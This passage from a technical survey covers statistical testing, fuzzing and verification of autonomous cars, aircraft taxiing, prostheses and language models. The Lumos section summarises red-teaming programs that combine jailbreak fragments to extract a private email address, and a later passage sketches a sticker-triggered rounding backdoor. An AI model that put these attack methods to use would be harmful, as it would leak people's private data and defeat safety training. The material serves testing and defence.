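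In the second case study, a drone flies along a wall in the wind, and proofs and assumptions cover 53% of scenes. After eight hours, the lower bound on its success rate was 99.81%, compared with 99.61% for testing the whole drone, both at 99.9% confidence. This gain is about what more sampling would give, since skipping just over half of the scenes lets the same simulator time cover about twice as many. The upper bound on the failure probability falls by about half, from 0.39% to 0.19%.

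Both studies used simple noise models as sensors. The braking car's "camera", for example, returned the true distance plus a small random error, so that study did not test whether a neural network can judge distance from images. Both bounds also apply only to the simulator. Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work.

Writing the braking car's proofs by hand took significant time, while Claude Code wrote the drone's in a few minutes. The proof assistant Lean checked both sets.

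### Joining short drives into long ones

Engineers can also divide the journey instead of the car. Suppose that a route consists of a straight road, a junction and a roundabout, and that an engineer tests each segment separately to show that the car collides in fewer than 0.1% of runs. She wants all three bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, so she gives each one a third of the 5% error allowance. The zero-failure rule then requires

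n ≥ ln(0.05/3) / ln(0.999), or 4,093 clean runs for each segment.

The probability of a collision anywhere on the route is at most the sum of the three bounds, 0.3%.

For a single route, simulating the whole route takes less driving than dividing it into segments. Reaching the same 0.3% takes 998 clean runs, which is 2,994 segments of driving instead of 12,279. Dividing the route is worthwhile when the same segments appear in many routes, because the engineer can reuse the runs.

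The sum is valid only if each segment's tests start the way the previous segment ends. If cars leave the straight road at 15 metres per second, junction tests that start at 5 metres per second say little about them. Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, correct for such mismatches with importance sampling, which gives each run a weight equal to

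(how often its starting state occurs on the route) / (how often it occurs in the tests).

Suppose that half of the junction tests start at 5 metres per second and half at 10, and that the car fails 2% of the slower tests and 6% of the faster ones, for a plain average of 4%. If 80% of cars actually arrive at 10 metres per second and the rest at 5, the slower tests get a weight of 0.4 and the faster ones 1.6, which raises the estimate to 5.2%. Reweighting cannot correct for speeds that never occurred in the tests.

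Some rules also depend on what happened in earlier segments. One rule in the study allows the car to nearly stop only once. A car that nearly stops once on the straight road and once at the junction breaks this rule, even though it follows the rule within each segment. The method therefore records how many near-stops have already happened and calculates how each segment changes that number.

Pomalapally and colleagues tested a neural driving controller on seven routes built from four kinds of segment, with four rules for each route. They estimated how often the car satisfied each rule by joining results from 1,000 runs of each segment, then compared this with estimates from 1,000 full drives of each route. The two estimates were within about 8 percentage points of each other in 27 of the 28 cases. In the other case, the full drives gave 31% and the joined segments 43%. The researchers attribute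 the gap to segments whose starting states did not match the end of the previous segment closely enough.

When each kind of segment was simulated for 15 minutes, in parallel, the joined estimates differed from the method's own results with the larger samples by an average of 2.9 percentage points. Estimates from 15 minutes of full drives differed by an average of 3.9 points. When both methods had the same total simulator time, their errors were almost equal, at 3.8 and 3.9 points, so the benefit comes from running segments in parallel and reusing them. The researchers give no confidence bound for a joined estimate, so it is not a guarantee, unlike the 0.3% in the example.

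### Certifying answers from language models

Sampling also works when the scene is a prompt. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, present a probabilistic programming language for testing language models and models that also read images. A Lumos program starts from a graph whose nodes can be objects, facts or questions. It draws some of the nodes at random, turns them into a prompt and checks the model's answer. In simplified form, their test of whether a model knows when a car should brake in the rain is:

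```
estimateProb 0.05 200 "Clopper-Pearson":
    obstacle = sample({barrier, nothing})
    image    = Scenic(car, obstacle, rain)
    answer   = model(image, "Is it necessary for the vehicle to stop here?")
    correct  = "yes" if obstacle is barrier else "no"
    toEstimate(answer == correct)
```

The first line specifies a 95% confidence interval from 200 runs. Scenic produces the image, and the correct answer is known because the program chose the obstacle. The result, which Chaudhary and colleagues call a certificate, is a statistical guarantee that, with 95% confidence, the probability of a correct answer under this program lies in the interval. The runs must be independent. For instance, if another language model judges the answers, it needs a new session for each answer so that one verdict can't influence the next.

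They tested LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, which have about 7 billion parameters each and are small by current standards. The table gives the intervals for the probability of a correct answer.

| Question | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | LLaVA | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Is it necessary to stop? | LLaVA | 19–30% | 58–71% |
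| Is it necessary to stop? | Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |
| Does a building block the route? | LLaVA | 58–73% | 48–63% |
| Does a building block the route? | Qwen2-VL | 76–88% | 81–91% |

In the tests of Qwen2-VL in the rain, the road was always clear for a right turn. In the failure that Chaudhary and colleagues print, the model's answer was excessively cautious, advising against the turn because visibility was poor. They describe its right-turn answers in the rain as critical safety failures, but LLaVA made a more dangerous mistake when it described the road as clear although a barrier stood in front of the car.

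The correct answer was always "yes" for the question about the right turn and always "no" for the question about the building, so a model that answered "no" to everything would get 0% on the first and 100% on the second without using the images.

Lumos can also describe attacks. One program draws a path of three related harmful questions, sends them to the model in a single conversation and counts the run as a success only if all three answers are safe. Another combines random pieces of known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training, into a prompt requesting a private email address. For each prompt, an external tool bounded the probability of a leak over all the outputs the model could produce. Across ten such tests, Qwen-3 with 4 billion parameters leaked the address with an average probability of at least 24%. When the researchers instead drew one answer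 per prompt with the model's default settings, the interval for the probability of keeping the address private was 94–99%. The two results differ because they concern different distributions of outputs.

A probability attached to an answer can be much weaker than a statistical guarantee. *PPDL* (Mandel, Baudart and colleagues, 2026) presents a programming language that runs a chain of language-model calls several times and weights the answers by how well they satisfy the programmer's checks. In one example, three of five runs produced the same wrong formula, but the checks gave a weight of 99.99% to the correct formula from another run. The weight helps to choose an answer, but it does not bound how often the program will be wrong on new problems.

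### When the bound no longer applies

The right-turn results show that a statistical guarantee can mean little after the inputs change. Qwen2-VL's guarantee was valid for clear weather but did not cover rain.

Engineers call such a change distribution shift, and sometimes they can limit its effect. Let P(x) be the probability of scene x in the tests and Q(x) its probability on the road. If no scene is more than w times as common on the road as in the tests, then

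Σₓ fail(x) Q(x) ≤ w × Σₓ fail(x) P(x),

where fail(x) is 1 if the car fails in scene x and 0 otherwise. If the share of night driving rises from 20% to 60% and nothing else changes, w is 3, so a bound of 0.1% becomes 0.3%. The engineer still has to know how common each kind of scene is on the road.

The formula gives no bound for scenes that the test program never produces, since no finite w covers them. Suppose 2% of real drives are in fog and the program never generates fog. Even if the other 98% match the tests, the car may fail in every foggy drive, so the best available bound rises from 0.1% to about 2.1%. More runs of the same program without a failure would hardly reduce it. Differences between simulated and real images cause the same problem on a larger scale, because they can affect every scene.

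The bound also does not hold against an attacker who can choose the scene, since one failing scene is enough. If a car fails in 0.1% of scenes, someone with a copy of the simulator can find a failing scene in about a thousand random draws, or sooner with falsification. Lumos tests against attacks drawn at random from a probabilistic program. This gives a bound for an attacker who also draws at random from that program, but not for one who tries many attacks and keeps the best.

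### Failures too rare to count

At 95% confidence, the zero-failure rule requires about 3/ε clean runs. Ito and Azumi's constrained runs averaged about 90 seconds each. Almost all of that time went to running and restarting the simulator and Autoware, and drawing a scene took less than a tenth of a second. At that speed, showing that the failure rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 runs, or about three days on one computer. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million runs, or more than eight years. Using more computers shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total amount of computing.

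Rare-event methods spend more of this time where failures are likely. One such method, importance sampling, uses the same weighting that corrects for mismatched segments. Suppose fog occurs in one scene in 1,000, but an engineer includes it in half of the tests. Each failure in fog then counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a failure, and each failure in clear weather as 0.999/0.5, or almost 2. If most failures happen in fog, a few hundred runs can reveal what would otherwise take hundreds of thousands. But if the failures happen in some rare kind of clear weather, the tests will probably miss them, and the estimate will be much too low.

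If engineers can prove that a car fails only under a combination of conditions that occurs in one scene in 10,000, they need to test only that combination. After 299 test runs under those conditions without a failure, they can claim a failure probability below 1% in those scenes and therefore below one in a million overall. ScenicProver divides scenes in the same way, although its proofs covered only 35% and 53% of them.

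Splitting, another rare-event method, breaks a rare failure into a series of more common steps. Suppose a car comes within 10 metres of a pedestrian in 1% of drives, 1% of those drives come within 3 metres, and 1% of these end in a collision. The collision probability is then one in a million. The engineer saves the state of the simulator whenever a drive reaches 10 metres, starts many new runs from the saved states, and does the same at 3 metres. With 10,000 runs at each step, she can estimate the collision probability with a relative standard error of about 17%. Simulating complete drives would take more than 30 million runs to reach the same precision.

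Splitting works only if chance events continue during the drive, since otherwise all runs restarted from the same saved state would end the same way. The steps also have to lead toward the failure. If most collisions happen because a pedestrian runs out from behind a parked van 2 metres from the car, few of the saved states will lead to a collision. The result is usually an estimate with an approximate margin of error, which is weaker evidence than an exact Clopper–Pearson bound.

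## Automated bug search in models and checking tools

Rare-event methods weight each failure by its probability, but fuzzing ignores probabilities and can therefore change inputs in any way that leads to failures. Engineers fuzz both learned systems and the software that checks them.

### The fuzzing loop

A fuzzer starts with a few valid inputs, called seeds, and repeats five steps:

1. Pick an input from the collection.
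2. Change it slightly, for example by darkening an image or replacing a letter.
3. Run the program on the changed input.
4. Record a failure if the result is wrong.
5. Add the changed input to the collection if it made the program do something new.

The last step saves most of the work. Suppose a program crashes when it receives the message STOP, which it checks one letter at a time. Guessing four random letters takes about 457,000 attempts on average. A fuzzer that tracks which lines of code run will keep a guess such as SQXV, because the S gets the program past its first comparison. It then changes letters of SQXV until one gets past the second comparison, and so on. If each change puts a random letter in a random position, the fuzzer needs only about 400 attempts.

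It is harder to tell whether an output is wrong, or whether an input has triggered new behaviour, in a learned system than in a conventional program. Bugs in conventional programs often cause crashes, but a network that misses a pedestrian just returns the wrong answer. Tracking which lines of code run also reveals very little, because a network does the same arithmetic on almost every input. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) measured this on 15 networks. Ten random inputs ran all of each network's code but strongly activated at most 34% of its units.

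### Judging an answer without knowing the right one

Differential testing means giving the same input to several networks that do the same job and checking whether their outputs differ. If one network classifies an image as a car and another as a face, at least one of them is wrong, and nobody has to label the image. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) describes the technique as a substitute for knowing the correct answer. It can't find a mistake that all the networks share. If they all learned from photographs without wheelchairs, they may all fail to detect a person in a wheelchair. Disagreement also isn't always an error, since two slightly different steering angles can both be safe.

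Metamorphic testing needs only one network. The tester makes a change that shouldn't affect the answer, such as slightly blurring a road image, and checks that the answer stays the same. Someone has to decide which changes are harmless, since rotating an image by 180 degrees doesn't matter for a photograph of a cat but turns a handwritten 6 into a 9. The method also misses errors that are the same before and after the change, so a detector that always reports an empty road passes every test.

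### DeepXplore and TensorFuzz

DeepXplore combined differential testing with a new substitute for code coverage. Neuron coverage is

(units whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test) / (all units).

Neuron coverage is based on the idea that different units respond to different features, so tests that activate more units exercise more of what the network has learned. Pei and colleagues give the example of a network that mistakes a face with a red nose for a car. Ordinary test photographs are unlikely to include a clown, so they may never activate the units for "nose" and "red" together. But neuron coverage counts each unit separately, so one photograph of a nose and another of a red car would cover both units without revealing the mistake.

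DeepXplore starts from an image x that all the networks put in the same class. It picks one network, j, and changes the image to increase

Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x) − λ₁Fⱼ(x) + λ₂fₙ(x).

Fₖ(x) is network k's confidence in the original class, and fₙ(x) is the output of a unit that no test has activated yet. The first two terms make network j disagree with the others, and the third raises coverage. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the terms. The tool finds a useful change by calculating the gradient, which shows how each pixel affects the sum. It can limit the changes to realistic ones, such as darkening the whole image or adding specks that imitate dirt on the lens.

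The 15 networks handled five tasks: reading handwritten digits, recognising objects in photographs, steering a car, and detecting malicious PDF files and Android apps. DeepXplore found between 789 and 2,000 inputs per network that caused a disagreement, starting from 2,000 seeds. One steering network correctly turned left on the original image but turned right, towards a guardrail, when the tool darkened the image slightly. Retraining networks on the generated inputs improved their accuracy by up to 3%.

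These results don't show that coverage helped to find the failures. In three runs on handwritten digits, Pei and colleagues compared the search with and without the coverage term. With the term, coverage was just over one percentage point higher, but the search found 10–14% fewer disagreements. They argue that the remaining failures were more diverse, because the images were on average 7–30% further from their seeds. But this distance measures how much each image changed, and two images that are far from their seeds can still reveal the same fault.

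Odena and Goodfellow (2018) argued in *TensorFuzz* that neuron coverage is too easy to achieve, citing a result in which 25 random images activated nearly every unit of a digit classifier. Their fuzzer instead treats the outputs of one or more layers as a point and keeps an input if its point is more than a set distance from all earlier ones. This measure works for many kinds of network, but an engineer has to choose the layers and the distance by trial and error.

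TensorFuzz was tested on three problems. The first was a digit classifier with deliberately faulty arithmetic that could return "not a number". The classifier was 98% accurate, and no image in the dataset triggered the error. TensorFuzz found a triggering image in all ten runs, while random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 attempts each.

The next test compared a classifier that stored its numbers in 32 bits with a 16-bit version, a change developers make to shrink networks. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 test images. By changing each pixel value by up to 0.4, TensorFuzz made them disagree for 70% of the images tried. Random search again found no disagreements with the same number of attempts.

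The third test used a small language model trained on Shakespeare. In 24 hours, TensorFuzz got the model to produce six of ten forbidden words, and random search got one. Both methods made it repeat words, so guidance didn't help with every kind of failure.

### Does neuron coverage predict faults?

A coverage measure is a useful guide only if raising it reveals more faults. Larger test sets usually have higher coverage and also find more faults, so a fair comparison has to keep their size constant. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) reports an experiment with 200 test sets of 1,000 images each. The sets contained different shares of adversarial images, which are altered slightly to mislead a network. The correlation between that share and an elaborate coverage measure was −0.54, so sets with higher coverage tended to contain fewer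 adversarial images. The share of adversarial images doesn't measure the number of distinct faults, since many of these images may exploit the same one.

*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found little relation between coverage and how well networks resist attack, although the coverage measures correlated with one another. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared the coverage of test sets with the number of faults they revealed, and concluded that coverage was not a good indicator of faults.

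In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) added a reward for higher neuron coverage to an attack that follows the network's gradients to find misleading images. This made the attack less effective. The result is stronger evidence than a correlation because the rest of the attack stayed the same.

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that researchers may have wrongly credited coverage for strong early results. Adversarial images exist almost everywhere in the space that coverage criteria divide up, while natural images are very sparse. A tool that searches for adversarial images will therefore find them whether or not it raises coverage.

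Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, found that a gradient-based attack exposed more failures than DeepHunter, a coverage-guided fuzzer. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, confirmed this on four datasets and nine networks. They also found no significant difference in quality between networks retrained on DeepHunter tests that had raised coverage and networks retrained on DeepHunter tests that had not.

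Experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that the fuzzer DeepHunter and gradient-based attacks reveal different weaknesses. Retraining a network on images from one method did not repair the failures found by the other. The failures remained even when the researchers restricted DeepHunter to adjusting pixels, as the attacks do, so its ability to rotate and blur images does not fully explain the difference. Engineers therefore have a reason to use both methods, even if neuron coverage isn't what makes the fuzzer useful.

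Supporters of coverage responded with better measures. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) accepts that the older measures correlate poorly with the quality of a test set. It proposes NLC, which measures how a whole layer's outputs are distributed instead of counting single units. In its experiments, tests guided by NLC found more varied errors.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that NLC can fall when a tester adds a test and can depend on the order of the tests. Any measure based on spread can have the first problem. If two tests give outputs of 0 and 10, the variance is 25, and a third test with an output of 5 lowers it to about 17, even though that test exercises new behaviour. Kim and colleagues also question the ranking of test sets that the NLC study treated as correct in its experiments.

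A more recent result suggests speed matters more than the choice of coverage measure. Graphics processors can run a network on many inputs at once, but older fuzzers test one at a time. In *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang and Sui (2026) built a fuzzer that searches a whole batch at once for violations, which are inputs within the allowed range that change the network's answer. They compared it with their own one-at-a-time version.

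| Images | Method | Neuron coverage | Inputs per second | Violations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | One at a time | 100% | 80 | 19,229 |
| Traffic signs | Batch | 100% | 407 | 73,316 |
| CIFAR-100 | One at a time | 57% | 15 | 14,562 |
| CIFAR-100 | Batch | 64% | 516 | 60,242 |
| TinyImageNet | One at a time | 59% | 11 | 16,890 |
| TinyImageNet | Batch | 70% | 395 | 23,125 |

Both methods reached full coverage on traffic signs and would look equally thorough by that measure, but one found almost four times as many violations. Violation counts can also mislead. The traffic-sign benchmark contains at most 45 problems, so the batch fuzzer found an average of over 1,600 violations per problem, many of them probably near copies. On TinyImageNet, testing 36 times as many inputs per second produced only 1.4 times as many violations.

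### Fuzzing the controllers of brain and eye implants

A visual prosthesis turns camera images into electrical pulses that stimulate the retina or the brain, so that a blind person sees spots of light. In experimental designs, a neural network called an encoder computes the pulses. Nobody can define the ideal pulse pattern for every image, but doctors and manufacturers have set safety limits. A fuzzer can check the network's output directly against these limits, without comparing it to a second network's output or to the output for a harmlessly altered image.

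Downing, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Fuzzing the brain*, tested six retinal encoders and three for the visual cortex. They used these limits, based on published device data and advice from clinicians:

| Limit | Retina | Cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Charge per electrode | 0.628 microcoulombs | 0.0204 microcoulombs |
| Total current at any moment | 6 milliamps | 3.6 milliamps |
| Electrodes active at once | 100 | 30 |

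A retinal electrode that delivers 0.7 milliamps for one millisecond delivers a charge of 0.7 microcoulombs, which exceeds the charge limit. Ninety electrodes that deliver only 0.07 milliamps each have a combined current of 6.3 milliamps, which exceeds the current limit.

Pulses must also be physically possible. Each one has two phases of equal length p, in milliseconds, and has to finish before the next begins. At a frequency of f pulses per second, this requires

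2p ≤ 1000/f.

At 50 pulses per second, a new pulse starts every 20 milliseconds, so two phases of 12 milliseconds do not fit.

The researchers compared 15 ways of guiding the search, giving each the same running time. Four were simple baselines, five used neuron coverage or variants of it, and six were new. They scored each method on how many violations it found and how varied those violations were, both in the images and across the electrodes.

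Two of the new measures gave the best balance. One divides each quantity by its safety limit and sorts the results into bins, such as 80–90% or 110–120% of the limit. The fuzzer keeps an image if it is the first to reach a bin. The other measure does the same for the network's raw outputs, such as the current at each electrode. Both beat all the neuron-coverage measures without needing access to the inside of the network, which a manufacturer may want to keep secret.

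The ranking depends on giving number and variety equal weight. A baseline that kept making small changes to its most productive image found far more violations than anything else, but those violations varied very little. An engineer who only needs one example could use the baseline, while one who has to repair the encoder would learn more from the new measures.

One retinal encoder, trained without any penalty for unsafe pulses, produced more than 500,000 violations of the charge and pulse-length limits. Training with penalties helped, but it sometimes reduced one kind of violation while increasing another. Penalising long pulses reduced charge violations but increased violations of the total-current limit. Penalising both long pulses and high frequencies left few impossible pulses but led to more charge violations. Penalising high frequencies alone reduced violations overall and lowered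 the error on validation images from 0.0625 to 0.0537, so safer training did not always make the encoder worse at its main task. All three cortical encoders produced violations.

All of these tests were simulations, and half of the runs started from general photographs instead of the encoders' own training images. Existing implants also have hardware or firmware that blocks or reduces unsafe pulses, so a violation means that the network's output specified an unsafe pulse. The safeguard would still have to fail before that pulse could harm a patient. But if the safeguard keeps changing the pulses, the patient may not see the intended image.

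### Bugs in inference software

A failure that a fuzzer reports is easy to confirm by running the input again. Mistakes in probability calculations are harder to notice. If inference software reports a collision probability of 0.1% when the true figure is 0.2%, the output looks normal.

Even drawing a fair random number can go wrong. Suppose a program needs a number from 0 to 5 and has three random bits, which give a number from 0 to 7. A common shortcut is to divide by 6 and take the remainder. Both 0 and 6 then give 0, and both 1 and 7 give 1, so 0 and 1 each come up a quarter of the time and the other four results an eighth of the time each. With 32 bits, the probabilities differ by less than one in a billion, and no ordinary test would detect it. Bagnall, Stewart and Banerjee (2022) note in *Formally Verified Samplers from Probabilistic Programs with Loops and Conditioning* that this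 bias has undermined cryptographic guarantees.

Markov chain Monte Carlo is a widely used inference method that explores possible explanations in small random steps. If a collision has two very different likely causes, the method may explore only one of them for a long time and appear to have converged on the answer.

Fuzzing can find some of these bugs. The tool ProbFuzz generates small probabilistic programs with matching data, runs them on several probabilistic programming systems and checks whether the answers agree. For example, if a detector finds 7 of 10 pedestrians and every detection rate was equally likely beforehand, the probability-weighted average of the possible rates is 8/12, or 0.667. If one system returns 0.667 and another 0.600, one of them has a bug or has not run for long enough. Small errors are hard to distinguish from chance, because even a correct answer typically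 varies by about 0.0013 with 10,000 independent samples. Once a program has triggered a bug, another tool, Storm, shortens the program by removing parts that aren't needed to reproduce the failure, so developers have less code to read.

Simulation-based calibration tests inference software without a second system to compare it with. An engineer draws a detection rate at random, say 0.7, and simulates 20 attempts to detect a pedestrian at that rate. She gives the software only the results, and it returns nine plausible rates. She counts how many of the nine are below 0.7. If the software is correct and the nine rates are independent samples, every count from 0 to 9 comes up about equally often over many repetitions. If the software is overconfident, the nine rates lie too close together, so the true rate falls outside their range too often and produces too many counts of 0 and 9.

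The test can still miss errors. In 1,000 repetitions, each count should come up about 100 times, with a standard deviation of 9.5. If a bug raises the frequency of one count from 10% to 10.5%, detecting it takes well over 10,000 repetitions. Each repetition requires a full run of the inference software, which can be slow. The test also averages over all the simulated rates, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. In the extreme case, software that ignores the data and returns random rates from the original distribution passes the test, because the true rate came from the same distribution.

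### Samplers with a proof

Bagnall and colleagues removed one source of error by proving their tool, Zar, correct. Zar turns a probabilistic program into a sampler that uses only fair coin flips. For example, to return "yes" with probability 2/3, the sampler can flip two coins, which have four equally likely results. It returns "yes" for two of the results and "no" for one, and flips both coins again for the fourth.

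Such a sampler could keep flipping forever, although the probability of this is zero. The proof therefore has to cover loops with no fixed limit, which makes it much harder. Bagnall and colleagues checked the proof with the proof assistant Coq. For every program the tool accepts, including those that condition on observations, the proof guarantees that if the coin flips are fair, the share of samples with any given result approaches the probability the program defines as the number of samples grows.

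Zar accepts only programs with discrete outcomes, rational probabilities, and loops that end with probability 1. The braking program in the first section would not qualify because it draws the gap to the pedestrian from a continuous range of 10 to 60 metres. An engineer could round the gap to whole centimetres, which changes the program slightly. The proof does not bound the sampling time or the number of coin flips. It also doesn't show that the program describes real streets or that the engineer has drawn enough samples.

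### Proofs that rounding can break

Most neural-network verifiers assume exact arithmetic. The rounding error in a running network is usually tiny, but in some networks it can grow as large as the output.

Suppose that a detector gives its confidence c that a pedestrian is ahead, between 0 and 1, and that the car brakes if s is above 0.5, where

s = (c + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216.

In exact arithmetic, s equals c, so a verifier can prove that the car brakes whenever c is at least 0.6. But many networks run on 32-bit floating-point numbers, and just above 16,777,216, consecutive 32-bit numbers are 2 apart. If c is 0.9, the computer rounds 16,777,216.9 to 16,777,216, and subtracting 16,777,216 leaves s at 0. The car never brakes, even though the proof contains no logical error. A verifier that uses 64-bit numbers would give the same wrong result, because those numbers have enough digits to keep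 c.

Simple road tests would reveal this car's fault. An attacker could make the fault harder to find by replacing 16,777,216 with the output of a unit that is zero unless the image contains a particular sticker. The car would then brake normally in tests but fail to brake when the sticker is in view. Rounding has led real verifiers to certify false claims, and this can happen without an attacker. Odena and Goodfellow cite evidence that networks can learn to exploit rounding during training.

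The order of the additions matters too. If the computer subtracts one large number from the other before adding c, the answer is correct. Graphics processors may add long lists of numbers in a different order each time, so the same network can give slightly different outputs for the same input.

A verifier can allow for its own rounding by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. To cover the car's rounding too, it needs the car's number format and must allow for every order of addition the hardware might use. The bounds become looser, so the verifier returns "unknown" more often.

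### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can fail because of rounding or, like any large program, because of ordinary bugs. A certificate lets a small, separate program check the verifier's result. For the earlier example y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), a certificate for y ≤ 0.5 can list the cases x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0, with y = 0 in each.

The checker confirms that the cases cover every x and that the arithmetic is right. In a larger network, each case has many inequalities, including the assumption that the property fails. The certificate gives a multiplier for each inequality, chosen so that the multiplied inequalities add up to something impossible, such as 0 ≥ 0.5. Finding these multipliers can take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. The checker can use exact fractions to avoid rounding errors.

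A hard problem can require millions of cases, and the certificate has to cover all of them, so storing and checking it may take a lot of time and memory. Producing a certificate also requires changing the verifier to record the steps of its proof, which is awkward for tools that get their speed from approximate arithmetic on graphics processors.

A certificate about the ideal network can also be valid even when the running network breaks the property. The car that never brakes would have a correct certificate, since s equals c in exact arithmetic. To find this fault, an engineer has to test the software on the car's own hardware, for instance by fuzzing it and comparing its outputs with exact calculations.

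## Trials on real vehicles and aircraft

A fault like that car's shows up only on real hardware, but *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) calls exhaustive real-world testing costly, impractical and dangerous. Engineers therefore do most of their testing in simulators and use a small number of real trials to check whether the simulated results hold in the real world.

### From 1,294 simulated tests to 23 on a track

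In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) took Scenic scenarios from a simulator to a Californian test track. The car was a self-driving Lincoln running the open-source driving system Apollo, and the pedestrian was a dummy on a motorised platform. In the scenario, the car turns at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and then carries on. The Scenic program varied the pedestrian's timing.

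The researchers first ran 1,294 versions of this scenario in simulation and scored each by how close it came to breaking a safety rule. They then chose seven, ranging from clear failures to narrow passes to comfortable passes, and ran each several times on the track, for a total of 23 runs.

Eight of the 23 track runs repeated cases that had failed in simulation, and the real car behaved unsafely in five of them (62.5%). The other 15 repeated cases that had passed, and the real car stayed safe in 14 (93.3%). Simulation was therefore useful for choosing track tests, since random choice would have used many runs on uneventful crossings.

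Both percentages are imprecise, with 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals of roughly 24–91% for the first and 68–99.8% for the second. Even these intervals are too narrow, because the method assumes independent runs and the runs were repeats of only seven cases.

The single unsafe run among the 15 matters more for a statistical guarantee than the three false alarms. The real failure rate is

s × a + (1 − s) × b,

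where s is the failure rate in simulation, a is the share of simulated failures that recur in reality, and b is the share of simulated passes that fail in reality. Suppose that an engineer has shown s to be 0.1%. If a is 62.5% and b is one in 15, the real failure rate is 6.7%, almost all of it from scenes that the simulator had passed. The true b for ordinary driving is probably much lower, since the researchers deliberately included narrow passes. But to show with 95% confidence that b is below 0.1%, the engineer would need the same 2,995 clean track runs as for testing the car without a simulator.

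Some of the mismatch came from the driving software, which varied even when the researchers repeated the same simulation, but the differences between simulation and track were larger. The car and the pedestrian followed paths of similar shape in both, but the smallest distance between them differed, which can change whether a test narrowly passes or fails. The track data also pointed to possible faults in how the software detected the pedestrian, predicted where they would go and planned the car's path.

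The experiment covered one car, one scenario and one simulator, all from 2020, so its percentages are weak evidence of how closely a current simulator matches a current car.

### An aircraft that lost the centreline

Boeing built TaxiNet, an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a runway, for a research programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. A neural network takes each image from a forward-facing camera on the right wing and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A hand-written controller uses the two estimates to steer.

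Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested TaxiNet only in X-Plane, a flight simulator, and never on a real aircraft. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Many tests started it up to 8 metres away, so the researchers relaxed the rule to

F[0,10] G (distance from centreline ≤ 1.5 m).

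The aircraft has to come within 1.5 metres in the first ten seconds and stay that close for the rest of the 30-second run.

A Scenic program sampled the time of day, clouds, rain and starting position. In more than 4,000 runs, TaxiNet met the relaxed rule 55.2% of the time, and in 9.1% of runs the aircraft left the runway altogether. The researchers then repeated the failed runs, giving the controller the true position instead of the network's estimates. All of them passed, so the network was responsible for all the failures.

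Plotting the results against each parameter revealed three causes of failure, including the dim light of early morning, when TaxiNet failed consistently. TaxiNet also veered off the runway about 1,450 metres along, where a second runway crosses it and interrupts its painted markings.

The third cause, the aircraft's own shadow, was harder to find. On cloudless days, TaxiNet did very well at noon and badly between two and three in the afternoon, although the images were bright at both times. The shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and then moves across it. To test whether it was responsible, the researchers varied only the time of day under a clear sky, once as normal and once with shadows switched off in X-Plane, which would be impossible at a real airport. Without shadows, the afternoon failures no longer came and went.

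Boeing had not told the researchers which images it had used to train the network, so they could not aim their tests at known gaps in the training data. They later learned the training settings, trained their own copy of the network and repeated the experiments, with qualitatively the same results. The figures here come from the repeated experiments.

They then trained new versions on the same number of images as the original, drawn from Scenic programs.

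| Training images | Runs that obeyed the rule | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| More scenes near the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining on varied scenes removed the dependence on time of day and clouds but did not fix the trouble at the crossing. The last version rarely left the runway there, but it still typically strayed by several metres, and it did worse than the other retrained versions along the rest of the runway. Adding images of the crossing to an existing training set reduced the share of successful runs from 82% to 73%. Fremont and colleagues call a 14% failure rate clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, but note that TaxiNet is a prototype Boeing never intended to deploy.

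The improvement may also be smaller on a real runway, because the new versions were trained on X-Plane images and tested on more X-Plane images from much the same scenes. The simulator also has quirks. For example, it seemed to draw rain only when the rain setting was about 25% or higher. Real airports do have shadows and crossing runways, so these failures are more believable than ones caused by altering single pixels. But tests in X-Plane can't show whether the original network would have failed on a real camera's image of a shadow.

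A later study of TaxiNet, *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), moved from testing towards proof. It looks for assumptions about the network's estimates that, if they hold, would make the whole system safe. The analysis divides the aircraft's position and motion into a limited number of discrete values, so its conclusions are about that simplified model of the aircraft.

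### Searching real recordings for a simulated failure

Rebuilding each simulated failure on a track takes a lot of labour. Kim, Shanker and colleagues (2025), in *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs*, suggest searching existing recordings for the scenario instead. Developers collect large amounts of real driving data and label it with the position, lane and behaviour of each road user. If a recording matches the Scenic program that caused a failure, an engineer can run the system on the real sensor data and see whether it fails again.

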